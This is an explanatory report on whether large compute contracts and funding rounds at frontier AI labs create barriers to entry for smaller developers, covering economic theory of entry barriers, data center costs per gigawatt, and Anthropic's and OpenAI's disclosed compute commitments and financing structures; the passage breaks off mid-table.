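# How frontier AI compute contracts and funding rounds affect entry by smaller developers

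## What would make a compute contract a barrier to entry?

Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that companies use to train and run AI models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability available and need a great deal of it. The largest developers have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time and signed contracts for computing capacity years ahead. Critics worry that these deals shut out smaller developers, meaning firms that train or substantially adapt their own models but have neither a contract on that scale nor a parent company with a large cloud business. Economists call whatever lets established firms keep out or hold back new ones a barrier to entry. They have never agreed on an exact definition, and whether a large compute contract qualifies can depend on which definition they use.

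### What a frontier lab buys

Training a model means passing a huge volume of data through it while adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large run uses a great many chips at once for weeks or months. Researchers also run smaller experiments to find out what is worth trying at full size. Once the model is on sale, answering customers takes chip time too. Training and experiments come before a newcomer's first sale and cost the same however many customers it later attracts. The cost of serving customers grows with their number, but by then they are paying.

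Chips need buildings, cooling and above all electricity, so the industry measures capacity in power. One gigawatt would supply around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The paper launched a database that the research group compiles from satellite images and building permits. Sites in the database took, or were on course to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt.

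Epoch AI's *Methodology* currently estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. A site also needs power for cooling and other overheads, so a gigawatt of total site power supports fewer servers and costs less, typically $30 billion.

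The brokerage Bernstein gave a higher estimate in October 2026, of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt of site power, according to 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news article on its research note. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, had given $50–60 billion a year earlier, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought then that Nvidia was probably basing its figure on later, more expensive chips, but even Bernstein's new estimate for Nvidia's Rubin generation is well below $50 billion. A range of $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of site power seems a fair working estimate.

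Bernstein's estimates by type of system, from the 财联社 article, were:

| System | AI chips per system | Cost per system | Cost of a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | $7.52 million | $39.5 billion |
| AMD Helios | 72 | $7.33 million | $35.7 billion |
| Google TPU v7 | 64 | $2.69 million | $39.0 billion |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | 128 | $5.03 million | $34.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | $4.13 million | $36.5 billion |

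A Google system costs slightly more than a third as much as a Rubin system, but a one-gigawatt site costs nearly the same with either. Each Google system draws about 80 kilowatts, compared with 220 for Rubin, so a gigawatt supports 9,783 Google systems (about 626,000 chips) but only 3,557 Rubin systems (about 256,000 chips). A newcomer that finds a cheaper chip therefore won't necessarily pay less for a gigawatt of capacity. It could get more or less computing for its money, because sites that draw the same power can differ in performance.

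Owning a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's model of a typical American site. The figure rises to $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Most of the expense is equipment going out of date, and electricity is a small part. Bernstein put electricity for a gigawatt site at $1.3 billion a year, even at a high tariff, compared with $6.6 billion in annual depreciation on a Rubin site written off over six years.

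Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the hardware, and hyperscalers and neoclouds buy it and rent it out. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Several frontier labs depend on these companies. In Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre that Anthropic uses, and Microsoft owns the Atlanta site that it shares with OpenAI. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a competing developer. Google and Meta use their own data centres. The record is incomplete because companies often keep their rental arrangements secret.

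A lab that rents compute pays a yearly bill instead of $38 billion at the start. But a provider that has to finance the data center will want the lab to commit to several years' rent in advance. Under a take-or-pay term, the lab owes that rent whether or not it uses the chips.

### Three definitions and a bill for $10 billion

Suppose a new lab must spend $10 billion before its first sale, and the incumbent once had to spend the same. By Epoch AI's figures, $10 billion would build about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT capacity, or cover the yearly cost of one gigawatt for fourteen months. Is that spending a barrier to entry?

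In 1968, George Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost of production that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear and firms already in it do not. By that definition the $10 billion is not a barrier, because both bear it. Joe Bain's 1956 definition treats a barrier as an advantage of established sellers, measured by how far they can persistently keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. By Bain's definition the $10 billion may well be a barrier, depending on the size of the market.

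*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show how a sunk cost can deter entry. In the model, a firm cannot recover any of its entry cost by leaving, running costs are zero, demand is linear, and each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given. If a monopolist would earn a gross profit of M, each of n competing firms earns 4M/(n+1)². Suppose entry costs $10 billion and M is $20 billion over the life of the investment. An incumbent with no competitors makes $10 billion after its entry cost. A second lab would earn a gross profit of only $8.9 billion, less than its entry cost, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. Entry is profitable for a second lab only if M exceeds $22.5 billion, for a third if it exceeds $40 billion, and for a fourth if it exceeds $62.5 billion.

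The incumbent's own $10 billion is already spent and can't be recovered, so it isn't part of this calculation. The number of firms that enter depends on what an entrant must spend, whether or not the incumbent spent the same. Stigler's test only compares the two amounts. Schmalensee concluded that antitrust should follow Bain, since the practical question in a merger or monopoly case is whether newcomers could undo a price rise. American courts have disagreed with one another. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, cite a 1984 appeal ruling that treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier, and a 1986 ruling by another court that applied Stigler's test and found no barriers in the insurance business.

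In *What is a barrier to entry?* (2004), McAfee, Mialon and Williams tried to settle the dispute over the term by dividing it in two. An "economic" barrier is a cost that a new entrant must incur and that incumbents do not or did not, which is close to Stigler's definition. An "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. They also distinguished primary barriers, which work alone, from ancillary ones, which only reinforce others. The $10 billion is not an economic barrier, because the incumbent paid it too, but it can contribute to an antitrust barrier when the newcomer does not know how the market will develop.

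Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab must spend $10 billion to enter a market that is equally likely to be worth $24 billion or nothing to it. Entering today has an expected value of $12 billion, for an expected gain of $2 billion. If the lab waits a year and enters only if the market proves valuable, it has an even chance of gaining $14 billion, or $7 billion on average, minus whatever the lost year costs. The lab therefore waits unless the lost year costs more than $5 billion. If it could recover the whole $10 billion on leaving, entering today would have an expected gain of $7 billion, and the lab would have no reason to wait. McAfee and Mialon classify sunk costs and uncertainty as ancillary barriers that combine into a primary one.

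So whether a compute contract is a barrier to entry depends largely on how much of the spending is sunk. A lab that buys chips can resell them at the market price, but if it spends the same amount renting chips for a training run that fails, it is left with only a disappointing model. If it signed a take-or-pay contract, it also owes rent for the remaining years unless it can cancel or sublet the capacity.

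A compute contract could meet Stigler's test if early signers got prices or delivery dates that later buyers can't get at a comparable cost. It could meet the antitrust test even without a difference in price, if it fills the available capacity and a newcomer has to wait for the next site. It would meet Bain's definition only if it helps its holder keep prices above cost. But if a newcomer would face the same price and delivery date had the incumbent never signed, then the high cost of AI is holding it back, not the contract. Commentary on these deals often fails to separate the effect of the contract from the high cost of AI.

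The test of delay is probably the most useful of the three here. A gigawatt data center takes one to three and a half years to build and AI models improve month by month, so if a lab gets its chips two years late, the product it planned to sell may no longer be worth much. The test is also the hardest to apply. Schmalensee wrote in 2004 that economists had produced very little theory, and essentially no systematic evidence, on what slows entry.

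### Why a growing market may not make room

In the model above, the cost of entry stays at $10 billion while the market grows, so the market can eventually support a second, third and fourth lab. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained why this may not happen in *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991). His argument concerns endogenous sunk costs, whose size is determined by the competitors themselves. Exogenous sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory, are determined by the technology and are the same for every firm.

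The argument holds only if buyers reward quality and firms can raise quality through fixed spending, which does not grow with sales. Suppose a further $10 billion spent on training would raise a lab's gross profit by a fifth. If gross profit is $20 billion, the improvement adds only $4 billion, so the lab doesn't make the investment. If gross profit is $100 billion, the improvement adds $20 billion, so the lab spends the money. Its rivals have the same incentive and spend it too, and a newcomer that wants to compete on quality must now spend $20 billion, when $10 billion would once have been enough. The market may therefore support no more firms than before, even though it has grown fivefold.

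Berry and Waldfogel (2003), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, found this contrast in American cities. A better restaurant meal mostly costs more per plate, and bigger cities have a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share of the market. A better newspaper costs more to write but hardly more per copy. Bigger cities have better papers on average, but their newspaper markets do not fragment. When quality is a fixed cost, they explain, a high-quality firm can also undercut its rivals' prices. In UK manufacturing, Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated where sunk costs were exogenous, but that this relationship did not hold in industries that spend heavily on advertising or research.

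AI training is more like the newspaper, because one run produces a model that can serve any number of customers, and a larger run has generally produced a better one. The comparison is imperfect because many current models give better answers when they spend more chip time on each question, which adds a cost that grows with use. Sutton's mechanism also weakens if a rival can reproduce most of the quality for much less than the leader paid, or if many buyers are content with less than the best. Even where the mechanism operates, big compute contracts may be a symptom of a spending race that would continue in some form without them.

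*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) expected a few companies to lead the market, because of economies of scale and because one general-purpose model can be adapted to many uses. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) added the risks that the market tips towards one firm and that companies combine several stages of the supply chain. The evidence since then is more mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (OECD, 2026) still describes significant risks to competition, but reports that prices for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, have fallen and that specialised providers give the technology giants some competition. Falling prices do not rule out a barrier to entry under Bain's definition, which compares price with cost, because costs may have fallen faster. The 2023 forecast also covered only the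 most advanced models.

### Four things a developer might enter

High concentration in one part of the AI industry is weak evidence of concentration elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues for examining each layer of inputs (compute, data, chips, power) separately, because market power can exist in any of them. The selling side needs the same separate analysis, because "entering AI" can mean at least four different things.

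The most expensive level of entry is the frontier itself, where a developer has to keep matching the best models available. Both of Sutton's conditions come closest to holding here. The $10 billion example and most of the worry about gigawatt contracts apply to this level.

A close follower sells a general-purpose model some months behind the best, usually for less. It can skip experiments whose results the leaders have already revealed, and it can buy its chips later. It still needs a large training run, so scarce or expensive compute would hurt it. Delay hurts it less than it hurts a frontier lab, as long as the gap between their models stays small enough for customers to accept.

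The quality of specialised models, such as those that transcribe speech or predict the properties of molecules, may depend more on rare data and expert knowledge than on the size of the training run. A developer that needs only one megawatt of IT power would face costs of around $8.5 million a year on Epoch AI's figures, a thousandth of the cost of a gigawatt, though a provider would charge a small customer more. Such a firm needs to rent a modest number of chips at a price it can afford, and other companies' gigawatt-scale contracts matter to it only as far as they affect that price.

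The last case is a developer that builds products on another firm's model, by adapting it or writing software around it, and pays for use. It needs little or no training compute of its own, but it is exposed to its supplier's terms, including charges that pass on the cost of the big contracts. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this position over two periods. An established developer chooses its licence fee and how open to make its model, a second firm adapts the model for users, and a new developer arrives in the second period with a competing model. Greater openness lowers the cost of adapting the established model but can also make the competing one easier to use. The adapting firm gets better at working with the established model as people use its application, which may make switching to the newcomer less attractive. McAfee and Mialon count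 such switching costs as a primary barrier, which can keep a new model developer out even without a shortage of chips.

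## How much money and capacity have the largest developers secured?

Reports of AI deals often add together money that investors have paid, money they will pay only if a developer reaches a milestone, and contracts, whether or not the developer can cancel them. Gigawatt totals can likewise combine working data centers, signed leases and plans.

Anthropic had to publish its obligations when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so the most complete count of its contracts comes from a small tracker, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceX (which has absorbed the developer xAI) own most of the compute they use, so their columns in the table have gaps. The operating figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), given in H100 equivalents, a unit based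 on the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $108 billion in three rounds, $117.6 billion at its listing | $122 billion in March 2026, $11 billion in November | – | – | $85.7 billion at its listing |
| Money sought or conditional | Up to $20 billion from Amazon | Up to $9 billion | $80 billion | Up to $95 billion | – |
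| Firm compute commitments | $681.6 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Conditional or terminable commitments | $213.8 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Commitments not shown to be firm | – | $730.4 billion | – | $65.2 billion | – |
| Operating compute, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW; 1 million H100 equivalents or more | 1.9 GW; 1.7 million | Under 2 million (DeepMind) | Perhaps 1 million (AI lab only) | 0.6–0.7 million |
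| Contracted capacity | About 15 GW | 10.5 GW in two recent deals; no full total | – | – | – |
| Forecast capacity | 5 GW in 2026, over 15 GW in 2028 | 5–6 GW in 2026, "low double-digit" GW in 2027 | – | – | 1.4 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 |

### Anthropic's money and its bills

Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, the last at a valuation of $965 billion. Its stock market listing brought in $117.6 billion before fees, more than those three rounds combined. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The other $26.0 billion came from a private sale of shares at the same price to seven chip makers and cloud providers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary. First-day reports,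 such as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), give $81.3 billion because they exclude the private sale and the extra shares that the underwriters later bought.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand. The proceeds of the listing would bring that to nearly $250 billion.

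Anthropic's obligations are much larger. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, left the total blank. An amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported. Nearly all of it is for computing and related infrastructure.

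Most of these promises are less than a year old. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws on the October filing, Anthropic's purchase commitments of a fixed or minimum amount rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while leases it had signed but that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Agreements after June added about $245 billion more.

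The annual payments are highest before 2031. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. This works out to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year for the fifteen years after that. The payments after 2030 are probably largely for buildings and power, because Global Data Center Hub found initial terms of 20 years in some of the power and data center arrangements, compared with five years for the equipment leases with Broadcom.

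$117 billion would cover about 14 gigawatts of IT power for a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that owning a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year. That is close to the capacity Anthropic says it is getting. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, put its rented and leased capacity at about 15 gigawatts, from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and more than a dozen other providers. The comparison is rough because suppliers add a profit and contracts don't always specify whether a gigawatt means site power or IT power. For example, a Louisiana campus that will serve Anthropic draws 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute.

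Most of the 15 gigawatts is not running yet. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, and Parekh cites the newsletter Measured AI's projections of 5 gigawatts for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. For comparison, Microsoft's entire Azure cloud ran on about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2023. According to the investor page inter.capital, the largest blocks of capacity are up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google chips that Broadcom will supply from 2027 through 2031.

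### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Earlier press reports gave $16.8 billion, a figure that predates the amended filing. Four quarters at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over twelve months under contracts Anthropic has already signed.

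Sales will probably rise above that level, though, as they grew 47% from the second quarter to the third. Even if growth fell to 10% a quarter, revenue over the next four quarters would be about $87 billion. That would cover the contracted payments but leave only about $16 billion for everything else, including any compute that Anthropic has yet to order. In the third quarter, it ordered a good deal at short notice, with $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost more than its multi-year contracts. The company attributed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly to that compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program.

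The contracted payments are also much larger than Anthropic's recent compute bills. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is about $22 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic has committed to pay roughly three times as much over the coming year. Its cash makes that manageable for a year or two. But the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 is well above even $250 billion, so Anthropic will need continued revenue growth or more money from investors.

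Some of the payments may never come due. Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing, $213.8 billion, or 24%, falls under agreements that have unmet conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A supplier may still need financing, a site or regulatory approval. These agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion listed for the first twelve months, so the uncertainty is mostly about payments in later years.

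Anthropic's firmest commitments are "non-cancelable" minimum payments for cloud capacity. Microsoft is due at least $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. AIStockWire adds that Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it.

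Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. inter.capital counts it as up to $45 billion, but capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out that either side can end it on ninety days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is certain at any time. Further deals with SpaceX had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October, according to Forlini.

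Funding can also be conditional. In April 2026, Amazon announced up to another $25 billion for Anthropic, with $5 billion provided immediately and up to $20 billion tied to milestones.

### Why one company has so many totals

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They mostly differ because people counted different things on different dates.

The $517 billion figure is a press tally of deals from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published in early September 2026, before investors could read a prospectus. The $475 billion figure came out on the day of the October filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives it as the minimum for Anthropic's future cloud computing purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and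 Microsoft. Agreements to lease chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion.

Forlini, writing for the same magazine on the same day, arrived at $542–567 billion by adding $417 billion of commitments to $125–150 billion that the company had only estimated for capacity from 2028 to 2031. She dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's figures of a little over $100 billion for purchase commitments and unstarted leases combined at that date. The later date seems more likely, given how fast the commitments grew in 2026.

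Anthropic's own figures of $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion include purchases and leases, along with agreements signed after the end of September. They exclude contracts without a fixed price, for which the company expected to pay another $150–175 billion. AIStockWire's total is lower, at $671.5 billion, although it counts contracts at face value and includes their upper limits. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of its total as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

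The measures in the October filing overlap, as Global Data Center Hub warns, so adding up purchases, leases and later agreements would count some obligations twice. The best figure for the total Anthropic has promised is $900.9 billion. The $276.2 billion in minimum payments is more useful for showing what it must pay the big cloud providers even if it loses its customers. Neither figure is comparable with the size of a funding round, since a round brings in most of its money at about the same time and these payments run for nearly two decades.

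The $750 billion figure is also confusing because it has been used as an estimate for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026) used it for OpenAI and compared it with The Information's count for Anthropic. Seven weeks later, Kahn used the same number for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's less visible commitments

OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 that grew to $122 billion by March. In November it raised the first $11 billion of another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had reportedly sought. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, says up to $9 billion more could follow.

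Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The $11 billion would cover about eleven weeks at that rate. OpenAI's compute spending was roughly equal to its net annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of the third quarter.

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, all from the Stargate data center project, and Microsoft for $250 billion, which OpenAI promised when it restructured in October 2025. The tracker lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. All other suppliers share the remaining $42 billion, approximately. Deutscher cites an earlier report, from July, of more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments.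 The two estimates are fairly close, given that OpenAI has not had to publish these figures.

It is much harder to say how much of the $730.4 billion is firm, because most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. Anthropic therefore looks more firmly committed than OpenAI, but that may only reflect what securities law has required Anthropic to disclose. Investors will learn more if OpenAI goes public in 2027, as it plans to.

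It is also unclear whether the suppliers can deliver. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is so large that it has raised doubts about its financing. In November 2026, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said the contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The company dismissed in advance any press reports to the contrary.

The dollar totals may also miss capacity. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported a single lease in August for more than five times the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, that campus would cost about $120 billion, excluding chips. The $42 billion left over in AIStockWire's count is too small to include it in full. That count was also published two days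 before Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported another contract, for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

A developer that leases a 10-gigawatt campus doesn't get 10 gigawatts of working compute right away, because even the first gigawatt of a large site can take years to build. OpenAI forecasts a total of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasters expect 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

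### The companies with other income

Google and Meta can pay for AI with income from advertising and their other businesses, and SpaceX can use income from its rockets and satellites. These companies don't need to persuade a landlord or a lender that their AI products will still be earning money in 2040. Their other profits also let them keep building through a bad year for AI sales.

Epoch AI estimated in May that worldwide capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and that capital spending was absorbing most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. These companies have since sought money from investors. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta sought up to $95 billion in a share offering in October, Radar Digital reported. SpaceX raised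 $75 billion when it listed in June. The total rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters took up their extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

SpaceX also helps fund itself by renting data centers to Anthropic, a competitor. Their first agreement is worth $15 billion a year for as long as both companies continue it. xAI still plans to expand its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Meta has its own data centers but has also signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. AIStockWire puts Meta's signed commitments at $65.2 billion.

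OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed, publicly disclosed contracts on AIStockWire's ledger. This share is a poor measure of market concentration because the ledger leaves out data centers that companies such as Google build for themselves, as well as unannounced orders, such as a small developer's purchase of a few hundred chips. Each company's share of the chips in use would be a better measure.

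### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI tried to calculate those shares for the end of 2025, starting from chip sales. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but some had not yet been installed. About 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to go into service, or 12 million if they take two.

OpenAI was the easiest lab to measure because it had disclosed its data center power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, using Nvidia's server specifications and assumptions about which generations of chips OpenAI had. A separate calculation based on the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 gave a broadly similar result. Epoch AI arrived at a share of 10–15% by dividing 1.7 million by 16 million,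 which gives 11%, and by 12 million, which gives 14%.

The evidence on the other labs is weaker. The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a rival with an interest in the comparison. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at an Amazon campus in Indiana and rented many other chips elsewhere, so Epoch AI put its total at the equivalent of a million H100s or more. xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had about 20–30% of the world's operating compute.

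Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute but use it for many purposes, so their frontier labs' share is hard to estimate. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and it uses some of the rest to rank videos and search results. Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI guessed that the frontier lab in each company used roughly half of its parent's compute, for a combined 15% of the world total. Adding this to the other three labs' shares gives 35–45% for the five developers with the most compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which would add at most about 5 percentage points. The five therefore probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI concluded, but its estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain enough that the true share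 could be several points higher or lower.

The two leading independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are gaining share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A lab whose computing power quadruples each year while the total triples increases its share by a third annually. Epoch AI illustrates this with a combined starting share of 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would grow to about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

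Epoch AI estimated that the two labs had 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and expected their compute to quadruple again in 2026 while the world's tripled. At those rates, their share would reach 20–27% by the end of 2026. Measured AI's later projection for Anthropic, from 1.4 to 5 gigawatts in one year, is consistent with growth at least that fast. The 20–27% figure is a rough extrapolation, and a delay at a few large sites could change it noticeably.

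The leading labs' share of the world's chips can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. Once they use most of those chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Epoch AI calculated that quadrupling every year from that point would require capital spending to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considered this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

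For a smaller developer, the leaders' rising share matters less than the amount of compute left over. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in a year while the world's total triples, the compute available to everyone else still grows about 2.8-fold. At the end of 2025, more than half of the world's operating compute was outside the five largest frontier developers. But much of that was used to recommend videos, run open-weight models (which anyone can download) or support work in fields such as biology and robotics, and its owners may not want to rent it out.

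## How do funding rounds and compute contracts support each other?

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations are about 6.4 times the $141 billion it had raised before its stock market listing, or about 3.5 times its total funding including the listing. Yet Anthropic owns very little of the infrastructure it uses. According to Global Data Center Hub, it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 3% of its revenue.

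Other companies borrow to buy the chips and build the data centers, and lenders lend to them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Funding rounds make that promise more believable. The contracts also help with the next round, since investors want to know that a lab will have enough compute to serve its customers. Suppliers often sell compute to a lab while also investing in it or guaranteeing its debts. Vendor financing is money that a supplier provides to its customer.

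### One gigawatt of Google chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) details the clearest example, a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Google was already a large investor in Anthropic. In April, it committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion available immediately. In June, it held about 14% of the company, with a contractual limit of 15%, according to Fortune (2026).

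Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, rather than from Google. AI XPV Platform is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one transaction. It borrows money to buy the racks of chips and uses Anthropic's rent to repay its lenders, who can claim the racks if the rent stops.

Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion. They release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. The debt has three parts:

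| Part | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom develops the TPUs with Google and earns money when Anthropic uses more of them. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold and make up what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. This promise to cover the gap between an asset's sale price and its owner's debt is called a residual-value guarantee.

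Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all the proceeds, and Broadcom would pay the remaining $15 billion they were owed. The B lenders would get nothing from the sale.

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's guarantee is worth, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. On $24 billion of debt, the guarantee is worth at most $660 million a year.

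The chips also need data center space. Fluidstack, a data center operator, will lease five sites with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of IT power and supply them to Anthropic. A separate company owns each site and borrows against Fluidstack's future rent. Together, these companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is delivered, and Google's guarantee takes effect at the same time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can take over the lease or pay towards the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Fluidstack's lease lasts at least ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips, so the buildings will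 probably need new equipment halfway through.

The loans for chips and buildings total nearly $50 billion. If the chips fill all five sites, the loans come to about $35 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's general cost estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Lenders are therefore providing most of the money, and Anthropic pays mainly through rent.

Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, reported that the parties meant to keep the chip deal off Anthropic's balance sheet. The vehicle owns the racks and owes the debt, so Anthropic doesn't have to list either as its own. But American accounting rules still require a tenant to record a liability for a long lease once it starts. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts, as Anthropic's $321.4 billion of unstarted leases did in June.

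### What the suppliers offer and what they get

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have offered it funding alongside a large order from Anthropic. The table leaves out guarantees and earlier investments, such as Amazon's $8 billion.

| Supplier | Money offered | Anthropic's purchase | Offer as a share of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 23% |
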